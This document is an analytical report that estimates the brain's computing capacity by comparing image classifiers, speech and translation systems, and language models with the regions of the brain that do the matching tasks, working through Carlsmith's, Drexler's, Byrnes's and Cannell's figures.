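They think the more accurate networks have learned to use different features from people. In an online game, people highlighted the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and the researchers then worked out which pixels most affected each network's decision. Up to a point, more accurate networks agreed better with people, but the most accurate ones agreed less because they had begun to use cues such as backgrounds and even watermarks. Training networks to use the features people had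 highlighted significantly improved their match to IT. The decline therefore depends on how the networks are trained and is not a fixed limit of this kind of model.

The two groups disagree about whether the match has levelled off or started to fall, perhaps because they tested different networks. Gokce and Schrimpf trained standard designs under controlled conditions, while Linsley and colleagues used networks that were already trained, many of them first on much larger collections of images. Neither group found that more accurate classifiers are still better models of the neurons. The functional method therefore can't estimate the compute needed for a full match by extending this trend, because the trend never reaches one.

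Much of this evidence also rests on very few neurons. Brain-Score's IT test uses the same recordings that Yamins and colleagues used in 2014. Newer data sets are larger in some respects. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), for example, describes fitting 162 networks to about 300 IT sites in two monkeys that had viewed 22,248 images.

Networks appear to do better on data from people. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared networks with brain scans that track blood flow. With linear maps, the best networks predicted activity in a person's visual cortex at least as well as another person's brain did. Many kinds of network got similar scores, so the paper concluded that this test can no longer tell good models from bad ones. Each scan measurement combines the activity of many neurons, which may make it easier to predict than a recording from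 a single site.

Comparing individual decisions is a stricter test. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measures whether two brains, or a brain and a network, lean towards the same answer on the same image. The correlation between two monkeys was 0.63 in V4 and 0.41 in IT, and the paper reports that deep networks diverge from the monkeys.

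### Whether explained variance is cheap

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording, whom Carlsmith consulted, has objected that explained variance can be easy to obtain. A network and a brain area both respond to the same pictures, so their responses will be related even if they process the pictures differently. The linear map makes a high score easier to reach. With 1,250 top-layer outputs and 168 recording sites, a separate weight for every pair requires fitting 210,000 numbers.

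Untrained networks provide the clearest support for the objection. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021), trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human IT than untrained ones. The untrained networks had random weights and couldn't recognise anything, yet they reached about 64% of the trained networks' score. Gokce and Schrimpf likewise found that some convolutional designs matched the neurons well before any training. Training doesn't change how much arithmetic a network does, so a moderately good score is poor evidence that a network has enough compute to do what the cortex does.

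The order of the layers is weaker evidence of resemblance than it first appeared. Researchers often find that early layers best predict early visual areas and later layers best predict inferior temporal cortex (IT). But *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes networks trained directly on scans of human V1 to V4 that did not need to develop the same ordered stages. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* also describes networks trained on brain scans. It treats accurate prediction only as a check on the model, on the grounds that prediction often reveals little about how the brain represents images.

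One reply to Kording is that researchers test their maps on images they left out of the fitting, so a map that was overfitted to the responses would fail. Another is that some of the variance is hard to explain even with a linear map. When Yamins and colleagues fitted the same kind of map to older models, the best of them explained only about half as much of the variance in IT as the new network did.

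*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) addresses how flexible the map between network and brain should be. No two brains are identical, so even a perfect model of one monkey's cortex would need some kind of map to predict another's. The paper proposes finding the most restrictive kind of map that still predicts one animal from another as accurately as possible, and allowing a network only that kind. It also runs the comparison in both directions, predicting the brain from the network and the network from the brain. A network with many units unlike anything in the cortex would do badly when predicted from the brain.

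The first test used artificial networks with the same design but different random starting weights, and each network stood in for an animal. Matching units roughly one to one was too strict to predict well. A seven-layer network used as the map predicted well but blurred the differences between layers. A linear map with a correction for the simple function that each unit applies to its summed input worked best. On recordings from mice and scans of people, similar maps predicted accurately and kept different brain areas distinct. This method answers the complaint that any flexible map will do, but it doesn't show that today's image classifiers would pass the stricter test.

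### What the comparison leaves out

Even a perfect score would cover only the part of a neuron's activity that depends on the image, and much of the activity in V1 does not. These scores count any change in a neuron's response between showings of the same image as noise. If, for example, changes in the image account for 40% of the variation in a V1 neuron's firing, a network that explains half of the explainable variance explains 20% of the total. Some of the variation between showings may really be noise, but some may be computation that the image doesn't determine.

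In mice, some activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) depends on the animal's movement and position. In *Modulation of Visual Responses by Behavioral State in Mouse Visual Cortex* (2010), Cristopher Niell and Michael Stryker found that most V1 neurons responded more than twice as strongly to the same pattern when a mouse was running as when it stood still. In *Coherent encoding of subjective spatial position in visual cortex and hippocampus* (2018), Saleem, Diamanti and colleagues had mice run along a virtual corridor with two sections that looked the same. Many V1 neurons responded differently in the two sections, so their firing depended on where the mouse was as well as on what it saw.

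Movement may affect the visual cortex less in primates than in mice. In *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023) recorded from macaques and found that the monkeys' movements affected their visual cortex mostly by changing the image on the retina. Mouse results are therefore a weak guide to how much non-visual work human V1 does.

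The tests also cover very little time. Cadieu and colleagues showed each image for 100 milliseconds and averaged the neurons' firing from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared. A typical image classifier makes a single forward pass and produces one set of values. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) presents evidence that neurons in the ventral stream change how they encode an image over time, and a single average doesn't show that change.

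Some of the cortex's work may be prediction. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) describes networks that learned to predict what the next eye movement would bring into view, and came to represent scenes in a way that aligned with human visual cortex. Training on tasks other than labelling objects can therefore also produce a resemblance, so a good match for a labelling network doesn't prove that the cortex's job is labelling.

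The networks' weights are also fixed, while the cortex keeps learning, and Carlsmith found no consensus on how the brain learns. Training an artificial network adds a backward pass, which takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and several of his experts favoured estimates that assume learning likewise doubles the brain's compute. If they are right, learning changes the estimate much less than the uncertainty about what else the visual cortex does.

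Finally, nearly all of these studies concern the ventral stream. A second route, the dorsal stream, runs from V1 towards the top of the brain and processes motion, among other things. *STSBench* notes that comparatively few studies have tested its neurons with natural scenes. In one that did, Mineault and colleagues compared networks that recognise actions with networks that estimate the viewer's own motion, and concluded that the dorsal stream is specialised for estimating self-motion. Image classifiers aren't trained to do this, so their compute can't be used as an estimate for the whole visual cortex without some allowance for the dorsal stream.

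## A whole-brain estimate from image classifiers

Comparing networks with neurons doesn't show how much compute a full match would take. You can make a cruder estimate by applying the general formula to the operation count of a network that labels photographs about as well as people do. Carlsmith got 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s this way. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, uses a much larger network and gets 8e15 FLOP/s.

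Carlsmith chose vision over other things that machines do well, such as arithmetic, because evolution shaped the brain to spot predators and food, not to multiply. Recognising objects is therefore a fairer test of what the brain's tissue can do. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many spikes, but a computer does it with one FLOP, so scaling up from arithmetic would give a far too low figure for the brain.

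### The cost of labelling photographs

Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) set out to build networks that do as little arithmetic as possible for their accuracy. They used a search program to try many small designs and score each on accuracy and FLOPs. They then enlarged the best design in steps, increasing the number of layers, the units per layer and the image resolution in fixed proportions.

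EfficientNet-B2 needs 1.0e9 FLOPs per photograph. On ImageNet's standard 1,000-category test, its first guess is right for 80.1% of photographs, and the right label is among its first five guesses for 94.9%. Carlsmith took the 94.9% figure as roughly human-level. The older ResNet-152 uses eleven times as much arithmetic and is slightly less accurate, at 77.8% and 93.8%. Carlsmith therefore began, as Moravec had, with an unusually efficient program.

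The count of 1e9 follows network designers' usual practice of treating a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, so by this report's definition of a FLOP the figure is nearer 2e9. But Cerebras, a chip company that sells hardware that skips multiplications by zero, says these make up 50 to 98% of a network's multiplications. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate leaves out such operations, and doing the same here would cut the count by a factor of 2 to 50.

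Carlsmith took his rate of ten images a second from Won Mok Shim, a neuroscientist, who told him that researchers broadly agree on it. Some experiments suggest a higher rate. People do better than chance at identifying pictures they see for 13 milliseconds, and in one study 65% of the selective neurons in monkeys' temporal cortex kept their preferences at 72 images a second. Carlsmith thought beating chance was too low a standard. Using 72 images a second would raise every estimate in this section about sevenfold. At ten images a second, B2 uses 1e10 FLOP/s.

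### How many neurons V1 has

Both estimates scale up from V1 by neuron count, so both depend on V1's size. V1 is a conservative base, in that it tends to make the whole-brain estimate too high. A network that labels photographs probably also does some of the work of later areas, such as V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, so attributing all of its compute to V1 overstates V1's compute. Dario Amodei suggested V1 to Carlsmith for this reason.

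The argument only works if the network covers most of what V1 does, which is doubtful. V1 neurons detect the direction of motion and combine signals from the two eyes, while a classifier receives one still image. Kate Storrs, a vision scientist at Justus Liebig University, also noted that 20 to 30% of V1 neurons don't appear to respond to visual stimuli (Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs, June 11, 2020* (2020)). V1 is therefore a cautious choice of region, but the estimate still needs a task share.

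The number of neurons in V1 is also uncertain. A 1995 estimate gave 140 million on each side of the human brain, or 280 million in total. Carlsmith suspected this was too low by up to a factor of ten, because newer methods had found far more neurons in chimpanzees. He cited one study that found 675 million in the whole of chimpanzee V1 and another that found 737 million on a single side.

The two studies agree once both hemispheres are counted. In *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number in chimpanzee primary visual cortex*, Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014) counted the V1 neurons of one 53-year-old chimpanzee. They flattened V1 from the right hemisphere and counted 652 million and 665 million neurons with two methods, then sliced V1 from the left hemisphere and estimated 695 million with a third. The animal's whole V1 therefore had about 1.35e9 neurons, close to the 1.5e9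 that the other study implies. The human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the chimpanzee's. If V1 takes the same share in both species, human V1 has nearly 3e9 neurons, the top of Carlsmith's range.

That assumption may be wrong, because human V1 isn't much bigger than a chimpanzee's. The LessWrong post puts human V1 at 11 cubic centimetres, and the V1 of Miller and colleagues' chimpanzee was about 10. The table compares several ways of estimating the human figure. The second row uses an area of 1,470 square millimetres, a depth of 2.5 millimetres and a density of 150,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, all from *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors*.

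| Basis for the count | Neurons in human V1 | Share of the brain's 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 estimate | 2.8e8 | 0.3% |
| Area × depth × density | 5.5e8, or 1.1e9 if the area is for one side | 0.6% or 1.1% |
| Human volume × chimpanzee density | 1.4e9 to 1.6e9 | about 1.5% |
| Chimpanzee count, doubled | 2.7e9 to 2.9e9 | about 3% |

The middle rows seem the most plausible, though both use density figures from other animals. They also describe a typical brain, and brains differ a lot. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, studied a single person's cortex partly because the size and position of cortical areas vary so much between people.

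Carlsmith found no good count for the visual cortex as a whole and used 1e9 to 1e10 neurons, or 1 to 10% of the brain's. The bottom of this range looks too low, because doubling the chimpanzee counts gives 1.6e9 neurons for V2 alone, and V1 probably has at least 1e9. The top is more than half of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the whole cortex, which seemed high to Carlsmith, but Konrad Kording told him that about half of the brain's hardware is used for vision. The total for the cortex is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages range from 10 to 21 billion.

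### The task share and the human-level factor

Carlsmith put the other uncertainties into the task share and the human-level factor. For the task share he used 10% of the visual cortex as his highest value, 1% as a middle value, and 1% of V1 as his lowest. He took V1 to hold about 30% of the visual cortex's neurons, so the lowest value is about 0.3% of the visual cortex.

His main argument against a much smaller share was that brain scans and spike recordings show a resemblance between the networks and the visual cortex. If the two shared only a tiny fraction of their work, such coarse tools would probably not detect the resemblance.

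He also tried a rough calculation for V1, using data from Cadena and colleagues' recordings of 307 neurons in monkeys. In about half of the neurons, the image accounted for an average of 28% of the variation in firing. Networks trained to recognise objects explained about half of that. Counting nothing for the other neurons gives:

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7% of the variation in V1's activity

Using 7% of V1 instead of 1% would lower the top of Carlsmith's range about sevenfold. But the inference from explained variation to capacity is weak, given Kording's objection that explained variance can be easy to obtain.

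Carlsmith used three values for B2's human-level factor:

- 10, for the size of the input. A typical classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, while each optic nerve has about a million fibres.
- 100, for a larger network called BiT-L, which copes better with ObjectNet, a set of photographs meant to avoid the biases of earlier collections. BiT-L is a ResNet-152 with every layer four times as wide, which multiplies its arithmetic by about 16. That comes to 2e11 FLOPs, so the ratio to B2 is closer to 200.
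- 1,000, for further improvements beyond BiT-L. He wrote that he "basically just pulled this number out of thin air", and he did not regard it as an upper limit.

Adjusting for input size is the easiest of these to defend, because a network's arithmetic grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. CoAtNet-3, a network discussed below, uses 5.9 times as many FLOPs for an image with 5.2 times as many pixels.

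People can also recognise many more kinds of object than ImageNet's 1,000, with one liberal estimate at 30,000. The extra categories probably add little compute. In the smallest EfficientNet, the final layer combines 1,280 values to score each category, so scoring 30,000 categories would take about 4e7 multiplications, a tenth of what the whole network uses. That assumes the earlier layers already pick out the features that the new categories need.

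### Carlsmith's range

In his middle case, B2 uses 1e10 FLOP/s at ten images a second, and a factor of 100 to reach human level raises this to 1e12. If that does 1% of the visual cortex's work, the whole visual cortex needs 1e14. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain needs 10 to 100 times as much, or 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s.

| Case | Task share, of the visual cortex | Same share, of the whole brain | Human-level factor | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
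|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3e16 to 3e17 |

The highest figure is about 30,000 times the lowest because the human-level factor varies 100-fold, the task share about 33-fold, and the neuron count 10-fold. Carlsmith paired the largest share with the smallest human-level factor and the smallest share with the largest factor, so the ends of his range are right only if all the guesses are wrong in the same direction. Other pairings give figures in between. For example, a share of 10% with a factor of 1,000 again gives 1e15 to 1e16.

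### The estimate from CoAtNet-7

The LessWrong post starts from a network at the other extreme. *CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined convolution with attention, which lets each part of an image draw on every other part, using weights that the network calculates from the image. The paper's largest network, CoAtNet-7, has 2.4e9 learned weights, and its first guess on ImageNet is right 90.88% of the time, a record when the paper was published. It uses 2.6e12 FLOPs to classify one 512-by-512-pixel image.

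The post assigns this network to V1 alone and uses the 1995 neuron count:

2.6e12 FLOPs × 10 images per second × (8.6e10 ÷ 2.8e8) = 8e15 FLOP/s

In the general formula, the human-level factor and the task share are both 1, and the scaling factor is about 307. Scaling by volume instead would give 2.6e15, since the post puts V1 at 1% of the brain's volume. Scaling by neuron count, but with 1.5e9 neurons in V1, would give 1.5e15.

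The estimate is in the middle of Carlsmith's range, but only by coincidence. The same calculation with EfficientNet-B2 gives 3e12 FLOP/s, about 2,600 times less. The next table repeats the calculation for several networks, using operation counts from Dai and colleagues for all but B2.

| Network | First guess right on ImageNet | FLOPs per image | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | 80.1% | 1.0e9 | 3e12 |
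| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.7% | 3.7e10 | 1e14 |
| CoAtNet-3 | 88.8% | 2.1e11 | 7e14 |
| CoAtNet-6 | 90.45% | 1.5e12 | 5e15 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 5.2e12 | 1.6e16 |
| CoAtNet-7 | 90.88% | 2.6e12 | 8e15 |

The last few points of accuracy take a great deal of compute. CoAtNet-7 uses twelve times as much arithmetic as CoAtNet-3 to get about two more photographs in a hundred right. If people are about as accurate as B2 on this test, nearly all of CoAtNet-7's compute is more than the matched task needs, but if matching people takes CoAtNet-7's accuracy, the estimate should not start from B2.

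Operation counts also reflect things other than the difficulty of the task. CoAtNet-6 and ViT-G/14 are equally accurate, although one uses 3.4 times as much arithmetic as the other. Training data matters too. The accuracy of a smaller network, CoAtNet-2, rose from 84.1% to 87.1% when Dai and colleagues first trained it on a larger collection of images, with no change in FLOPs per photograph.

Moravec made a similar estimate for the visual system in the 1970s, which a reader quotes in the comments on the LessWrong post. He multiplied a million optic nerve fibres by a thousand layers of processing and ten images a second to get 1e10 simple operations per second. He later allowed 100 instructions for detecting an edge. If each simple operation takes that many, the visual system needs 1e12 instructions per second, which is 100 times what B2 uses and about a twenty-fifth of what CoAtNet-7 uses.

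The post also makes a rough estimate for learning. It puts the training of CoAtNet-7 at 2e23 FLOPs, spreads this over 18 years of life and scales it to the whole brain to get 5e16 FLOP/s. However, the stated inputs give about 1e17 FLOP/s.

### What the network doesn't do

The post lists four objections to its estimate, and its author nearly didn't publish it because of them. All four concern work the visual cortex does that a classifier of still images doesn't.

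The eye has a much higher resolution than the network's input, but this hardly changes the estimate. Only about a million fibres carry signals out of each eye, and a 512-by-512 colour image already contains about 800,000 numbers, so the gap measured at the optic nerve is a factor of one to three. The retina has about 120 million rods, the receptors for dim light, while the image has about a quarter of a million pixels. Scaling compute by that ratio would raise the estimate to about 4e18, but the rods' signals reach the brain only through the optic nerve.

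Eye movements are harder to allow for. The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its view, and the brain builds up a scene from a series of glances. A program that did this would need extra compute to combine the glances, but it might also save some by not processing the whole scene in detail at once. Storrs made the related point that much of the apparent richness of human vision is an illusion, since people don't see sharply or in colour at the edges of their view.

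The remaining objections are that the brain builds something like a three-dimensional model of the scene and that it tracks motion and change over time. The post notes that V1 may not build the three-dimensional model, and that areas V2 to V5 may do some of the work on motion. An estimate that counts only V1 can leave work done in other areas out of the matched task, but it has to assume that the rest of the cortex needs about as much compute per neuron as V1.

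Storrs thought this kind of work was most of vision, and that naming the main object in a picture was only a tiny part. She thought the visual system probably recognises objects only after working out the layout of the space, the materials and what a person could do with each thing. Adam Marblestone suggested that the visual cortex might mainly predict what will happen next, in which case labelling photographs would be a poor guide to its work.

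EfficientDet-D7, which performs the broader task of locating the objects in an image, uses about 3e11 FLOPs per image, 300 times as many as B2. Carlsmith noted that starting from such a network could add a few orders of magnitude to his estimates, though the network would also cover more of the visual cortex's work and so justify a larger task share.

### Which assumption matters most

The table shows how much the answer changes when one term goes from its lowest to its highest value in these two estimates and the others stay fixed.

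| Term | Lowest and highest values | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of network | EfficientNet-B2, CoAtNet-7 | 2,600 times |
| Human-level factor | 10, 1,000 | 100 times |
| Task share | 1% of V1, all of V1 | 100 times |
| Neurons in V1 | 2.8e8, 2.9e9 | 10 times |
| Images per second | 10, 72 | 7 times |

The choice of network matters most, but it overlaps with the human-level factor, since a more accurate network should get a smaller factor. In Carlsmith's terms, the post in effect gives B2 a human-level factor of 2,600, more than double his highest value. Better tests of people and networks on the same images could narrow the uncertainty in both the choice of network and the factor.

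The task share is the harder problem. Its range in the table is smaller only because Carlsmith stopped at 1% of V1, and he doubted that the fraction has a true value. Counting neurons more carefully wouldn't help, because the visual cortex has no set of neurons that only labels photographs.

Carlsmith called his values for these two terms "very made-up" and gave the result less weight than his mechanistic estimate of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. But he took it as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low. To get a whole-brain figure well above 1e17, he had to suppose that B2 uses only about 0.1% of the compute of a model that would itself cover only about 1% of V1, which seemed extreme to him.

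CoAtNet-7 weakens even this conclusion. If CoAtNet-7 does 1% of V1's work, the same calculation gives 8e17 FLOP/s without any human-level factor. If V1 has ten times as many neurons, the most the chimpanzee counts suggest, the figure drops to 8e16, back inside the mechanistic range. Carlsmith's reassurance therefore depends on B2 being a fair measure of the task, or on V1 having far more neurons than the 1995 estimate.

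## Estimates from speech, translation and language models

An estimate from the visual cortex depends on a guess about how much of that region's capacity goes to labelling photographs. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made similar guesses for labelling images, transcribing speech and translating text. He then asked how wrong each guess would have to be before a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s fell short of a human brain. He chose that speed because a laboratory could already afford it. In 2017 Nvidia introduced a machine rated at 9.6e14 FLOP/s for about $150,000.

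### Immediate neural activity

A person translating a sentence is also seeing the page, sitting upright and hearing sounds in the room. Drexler used the term "immediate neural activity" for all the activity that the brain could apply to tasks at a given moment. He left out the formation of long-term memories, because people and machines learn in very different ways. For each machine task, he asked what fraction of this activity a neural system would need to do the same thing. The estimate for the brain then takes one step:

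Whole-brain compute = machine's FLOP/s ÷ fraction of the brain's activity

In the general formula, Drexler's fraction is the task share divided by the scaling factor, and the human-level factor is 1. If a task takes 1% of a region's activity and the region accounts for 10% of the brain's activity, the fraction is 0.1%.

This version doesn't need a region devoted to one task, because a task can draw on small parts of several regions and only the total matters. It also doesn't require identifying the neurons involved, which was a problem for Kurzweil's estimate from hearing. But nobody has measured the fraction, and Drexler acknowledged that no neural system does exactly what the machine does. He invited readers to choose their own values from neuroscience, introspection and personal judgement. For his own, he mostly started from the sizes of brain regions, as other estimators do.

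Using size in place of activity probably makes Drexler's estimates for the brain too high. The tissue a task needs tends to be more active than usual during the task, which is how brain scanners detect it, so its share of the brain's activity is larger than its share of the brain's volume. Drexler compared this to mixture-of-experts networks, which contain many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few for each input. He cited work in which this design gave a network 100 to 1,000 times the capacity with little extra arithmetic.

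Drexler compared the share of a 1e15 FLOP/s reference machine that a program uses with the share of the brain's activity that the matching task takes up. The programs he chose run on the same sort of hardware as the reference machine, so the comparison roughly accounts for limits such as memory speed.

### Three tasks

Drexler used three systems that he took to be roughly as good as people at their narrow tasks. Google's Inception networks need about 1e10 FLOP/s to sort ten images a second into 1,000 categories. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 needs about 1e9 FLOP/s to transcribe English or Mandarin speech in real time. Google's neural translation system needs about 1e11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second.

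He assumed that labelling images takes 1% of the visual cortex, which makes up more than 10% of the brain. He assumed that transcribing speech takes 10% of the cortex that handles sound and meaning, which he put at more than 1% of the brain. For translation he proposed 1% of the brain's activity, to cover vocabulary, syntax and idiom but not broader understanding.

| Task | Machine, FLOP/s | Drexler's fraction of brain activity | Whole brain, FLOP/s | Fraction that would put the brain at 1e15 |
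|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images | 1e10 | 0.1% | 1e13 | 0.001% |
| Transcribing speech | 1e9 | 0.1% | 1e12 | 0.0001% |
| Translating text | 1e11 | 1% | 1e13 | 0.01% |

Drexler estimated that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s had 100 times the brain's capacity based on images and translation, and 1,000 times based on speech. The whole-brain figures in the table are calculated from those ratios.

Drexler's main argument rests on the fractions in the last column. If activity were spread evenly over the brain's 1e11 neurons, they would amount to a million neurons for labelling images, 100,000 for transcribing speech and 10 million for translating. He thought it implausible that such substantial tasks would all need so little of the brain. He concluded that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity, and that it has about 10 or more times the brain's capacity,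 which would put the brain at about 1e14 FLOP/s or less.

For images, he cautiously used a fraction of 0.1%. He thought it would be hard to defend a fraction below that or above 10% for the kind of early visual processing that these networks do. Using 10% would put the brain at only 1e11 FLOP/s.

As a check, Drexler used Moravec's retina comparison, which gives a ratio of 10. He argued that tissue in most of the brain is less active than a working retina, and that allowing for this would raise the ratio above 100. He cited no measurement for the adjustment. Moravec had instead assumed that the rest of the brain is about as active as the visual system.

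### How much error the conclusion can absorb

Drexler's estimates do not adjust for machines doing the task worse than people. If his fractions are right, his conclusion would hold even if matching people took up to 100 times the compute for images and translation, or up to 1,000 times for speech.

For images, Carlsmith's middle case of 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s leaves none of that margin. Most of the difference comes from his factor of 100 for reaching human level, and the rest from his sizing the visual cortex by neuron count, where Drexler used volume. Even so, after weighing all his methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough.

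Speech has the widest margin but also the narrowest task. Drexler described transcription as partly auditory and partly linguistic, "but at a low semantic level". People usually understand a sentence as they hear it and use that understanding to work out unclear words, so it is hard to say how much of the brain's activity belongs to transcription alone.

Translation raises a similar problem. Google's system used one set of weights for many language pairs and appeared to represent a sentence's meaning independently of any one language. Drexler took this as a sign of some depth, though he thought nobody could quantify it. Human translators also draw on knowledge of the subject, which Drexler excluded from his 1%.

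The agreement between the three tasks is weaker support than it looks, because one person chose all three fractions, in round numbers. But his conclusion doesn't depend on close agreement. To reject it, a sceptic would have to explain why each of several different tasks uses only a tiny part of the brain, or why the machines fall far short of people on all of them.

Drexler extended the comparison to learning. A machine with 1e15 FLOP/s could train the image and speech systems in a few hours (about 1e19 FLOPs each) and the translation system in a couple of weeks (about 1e21 FLOPs). People take months or years to learn the same things. He conceded that the networks needed enormous amounts of data and generalised less well than people.

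### The language network

Language models can do much more of what people do with language than transcription programs can. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It can write, translate and answer questions by adding one token after another.

The language network is the part of the brain to compare with a language model. Neuroscientists usually locate it by scanning people while they read or hear sentences, and again while they read or hear strings of invented words. Several areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond much more strongly to the sentences.

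These areas may cover only a few centimetres of cortex. If their volume is about 5 cubic centimetres, they make up roughly 1% of the cortex. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, uses a broader definition. Byrnes counted every area that mainly stores the kind of information found in a large language model, including facts about the world. His list includes parts of the temporal lobe, the angular gyrus, the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, and he estimated the total at "at least 10%ish" of the cortex.

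The difference between 1% and 10% matters because the two definitions match different parts of a language model's work. The narrow network handles words and grammar. People who lose most of their language after a stroke can often still reason and do arithmetic, so reasoning must depend largely on other areas. A language model uses the same weights for language, reasoning and arithmetic.

At the smaller size, the language network and an early large model have similar numbers of connections. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) gives the cortex 1.6e13 synapses, assuming 1,000 for each of its 16 billion neurons. One percent of the cortex would then have 1.6e11 synapses, almost as many as the 1.75e11 weights of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. But 1,000 synapses per neuron is at the low end of the usual range. At 150 million synapses per cubic millimetre, 5 cubic centimetres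 of cortex would have about 7.5e11, four times the number of weights in GPT-3.

### What the resemblance shows

Researchers compare language models with the language network much as they compare image classifiers with the visual cortex, by using the values inside a model to predict people's brain activity. *The neural architecture of language* (2021) reported that the best models predicted nearly all the explainable variance in some recordings. Scans of people reading sentences are noisy, though, so the explainable variance was only a small share of the total.

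As with image classifiers, language models don't keep becoming more like the brain as they improve. *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the correlation between a model and the language network peaks fairly early in training, though the model's performance keeps improving. Perhaps the early gains are in grammar and word use, and the later ones in knowledge and reasoning, which people handle outside the language network. Training changes the correlation but not the model's arithmetic per token, so the correlation is as poor a guide to compute as it was for vision.

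Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who also writes on LessWrong about brains and AI, disagreed about what the resemblance means. Cannell argued that language models and the language cortex perform mostly the same computation on very different hardware, "because the task itself determines the solution". Byrnes replied with a hypothetical case in which the visual cortex really is a convolutional network, but scientists have only invented networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They would find similar features in similar layers and wrongly conclude that the cortex was fully connected too.

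His example matters for compute as well as neuroscience. A fully connected network can need far more arithmetic than a convolutional one to do the same job, so two systems with similar features can require very different amounts of compute.

### Byrnes and Cannell on GPT-3

Their exchange also contains the numbers for a functional estimate, though neither man presented it as one. Cannell had suggested that the brain uses so many synapses because this saves arithmetic. Byrnes doubted it and compared the brain with GPT-3. He had already set 1e14 FLOP/s as a generous upper limit for the brain, based on synapse and spike counts. At that rate, a tenth of the cortex would do about 3e12 FLOPs in 0.3 seconds, his guess at how long a thought takes. He estimated that GPT-3 needs 3e11 FLOPs for one forward and one backward pass, the second to allow for learning. GPT-3 therefore seemed to need a tenth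 as much arithmetic as the brain for a thought.

The same figures can run in the other direction, without the 1e14:

3e11 FLOPs ÷ 0.3 seconds ÷ 10% of the cortex = 1e13 FLOP/s

Cannell replied that the count for GPT-3 was too low because each weight takes about two operations per pass. The two passes therefore need closer to 8e11 FLOPs, which would raise the estimate to about 3e13. He thought the brain and GPT-3 used about the same amount of arithmetic, within the uncertainty. Both calculations assume that one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes about as much as 0.3 seconds of thinking, an analogy Byrnes himself called vague.

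More importantly, Cannell argued that the size a network needs depends on how much text it learns from. He estimated that GPT-3 trained on nearly 1,000 times as many words as a person encounters, which let it reach a given skill with fewer weights. He compared the brain to a much larger network trained on much less text. If he is right, the compute used to run a language model is enough to use language after training on a large part of the internet, but a machine that had to learn from one lifetime of reading and conversation might need many more weights, and more compute to run them. Byrnes thought that people learn from less text mainly because the brain uses a different learning algorithm, and that size explains little of the difference.

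In an earlier post, *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell extrapolated from the test scores of GPT models and expected rough human parity to take a bit more than 1e14 weights, about as many as the brain has synapses. A network of that size would need about 7e14 FLOP/s to run at ordinary speaking speed. Models with less than a hundredth as many weights have since matched people on many written tests, so the extrapolation was too high, at least for those tests.

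Byrnes put a 75% probability on a single gaming computer with Nvidia's RTX 4090 card being enough to run a machine with human-level intelligence, given a few years to refine the software. Cannell thought that about 1,000 such cards might be necessary, because of memory rather than arithmetic. For example, GPT-3 needs about 1e12 FLOP/s to produce three tokens a second, roughly 1% of the card's peak speed. But it also has to read all its weights for each token, which at two bytes per weight takes about 1e12 bytes a second, the most the card's memory can deliver. The weights would also fill the memory of about 15 cards.

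### A language model at speaking speed

A simpler calculation uses a model whose size is public and assumes it produces text as fast as a person talks. The arithmetic below is original to this report.

A speaker at an ordinary pace produces about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second. English text averages about four tokens for every three words, so the model has to produce 3.3 tokens a second. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released in 2024 with its weights open to download, has 4.05e11 weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token:

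4.05e11 weights × 2 FLOPs × 3.3 tokens per second = 2.7e12 FLOP/s

The whole cortex needs 2.7e13 FLOP/s if the model does the work of 10% of it, and 2.7e14 FLOP/s if the model does the work of 1%. The table gives the same calculation for other models, rounded to one digit.

| Model | Weights used per token | At speaking speed, FLOP/s | Cortex, if the share is 10% | Cortex, if the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
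| Llama 3.1 8B | 8e9 | 5e10 | 5e11 | 5e12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7e10 | 2e11 | 2e12 | 2e13 |
| GPT-3 | 1.75e11 | 1e12 | 1e13 | 1e14 |
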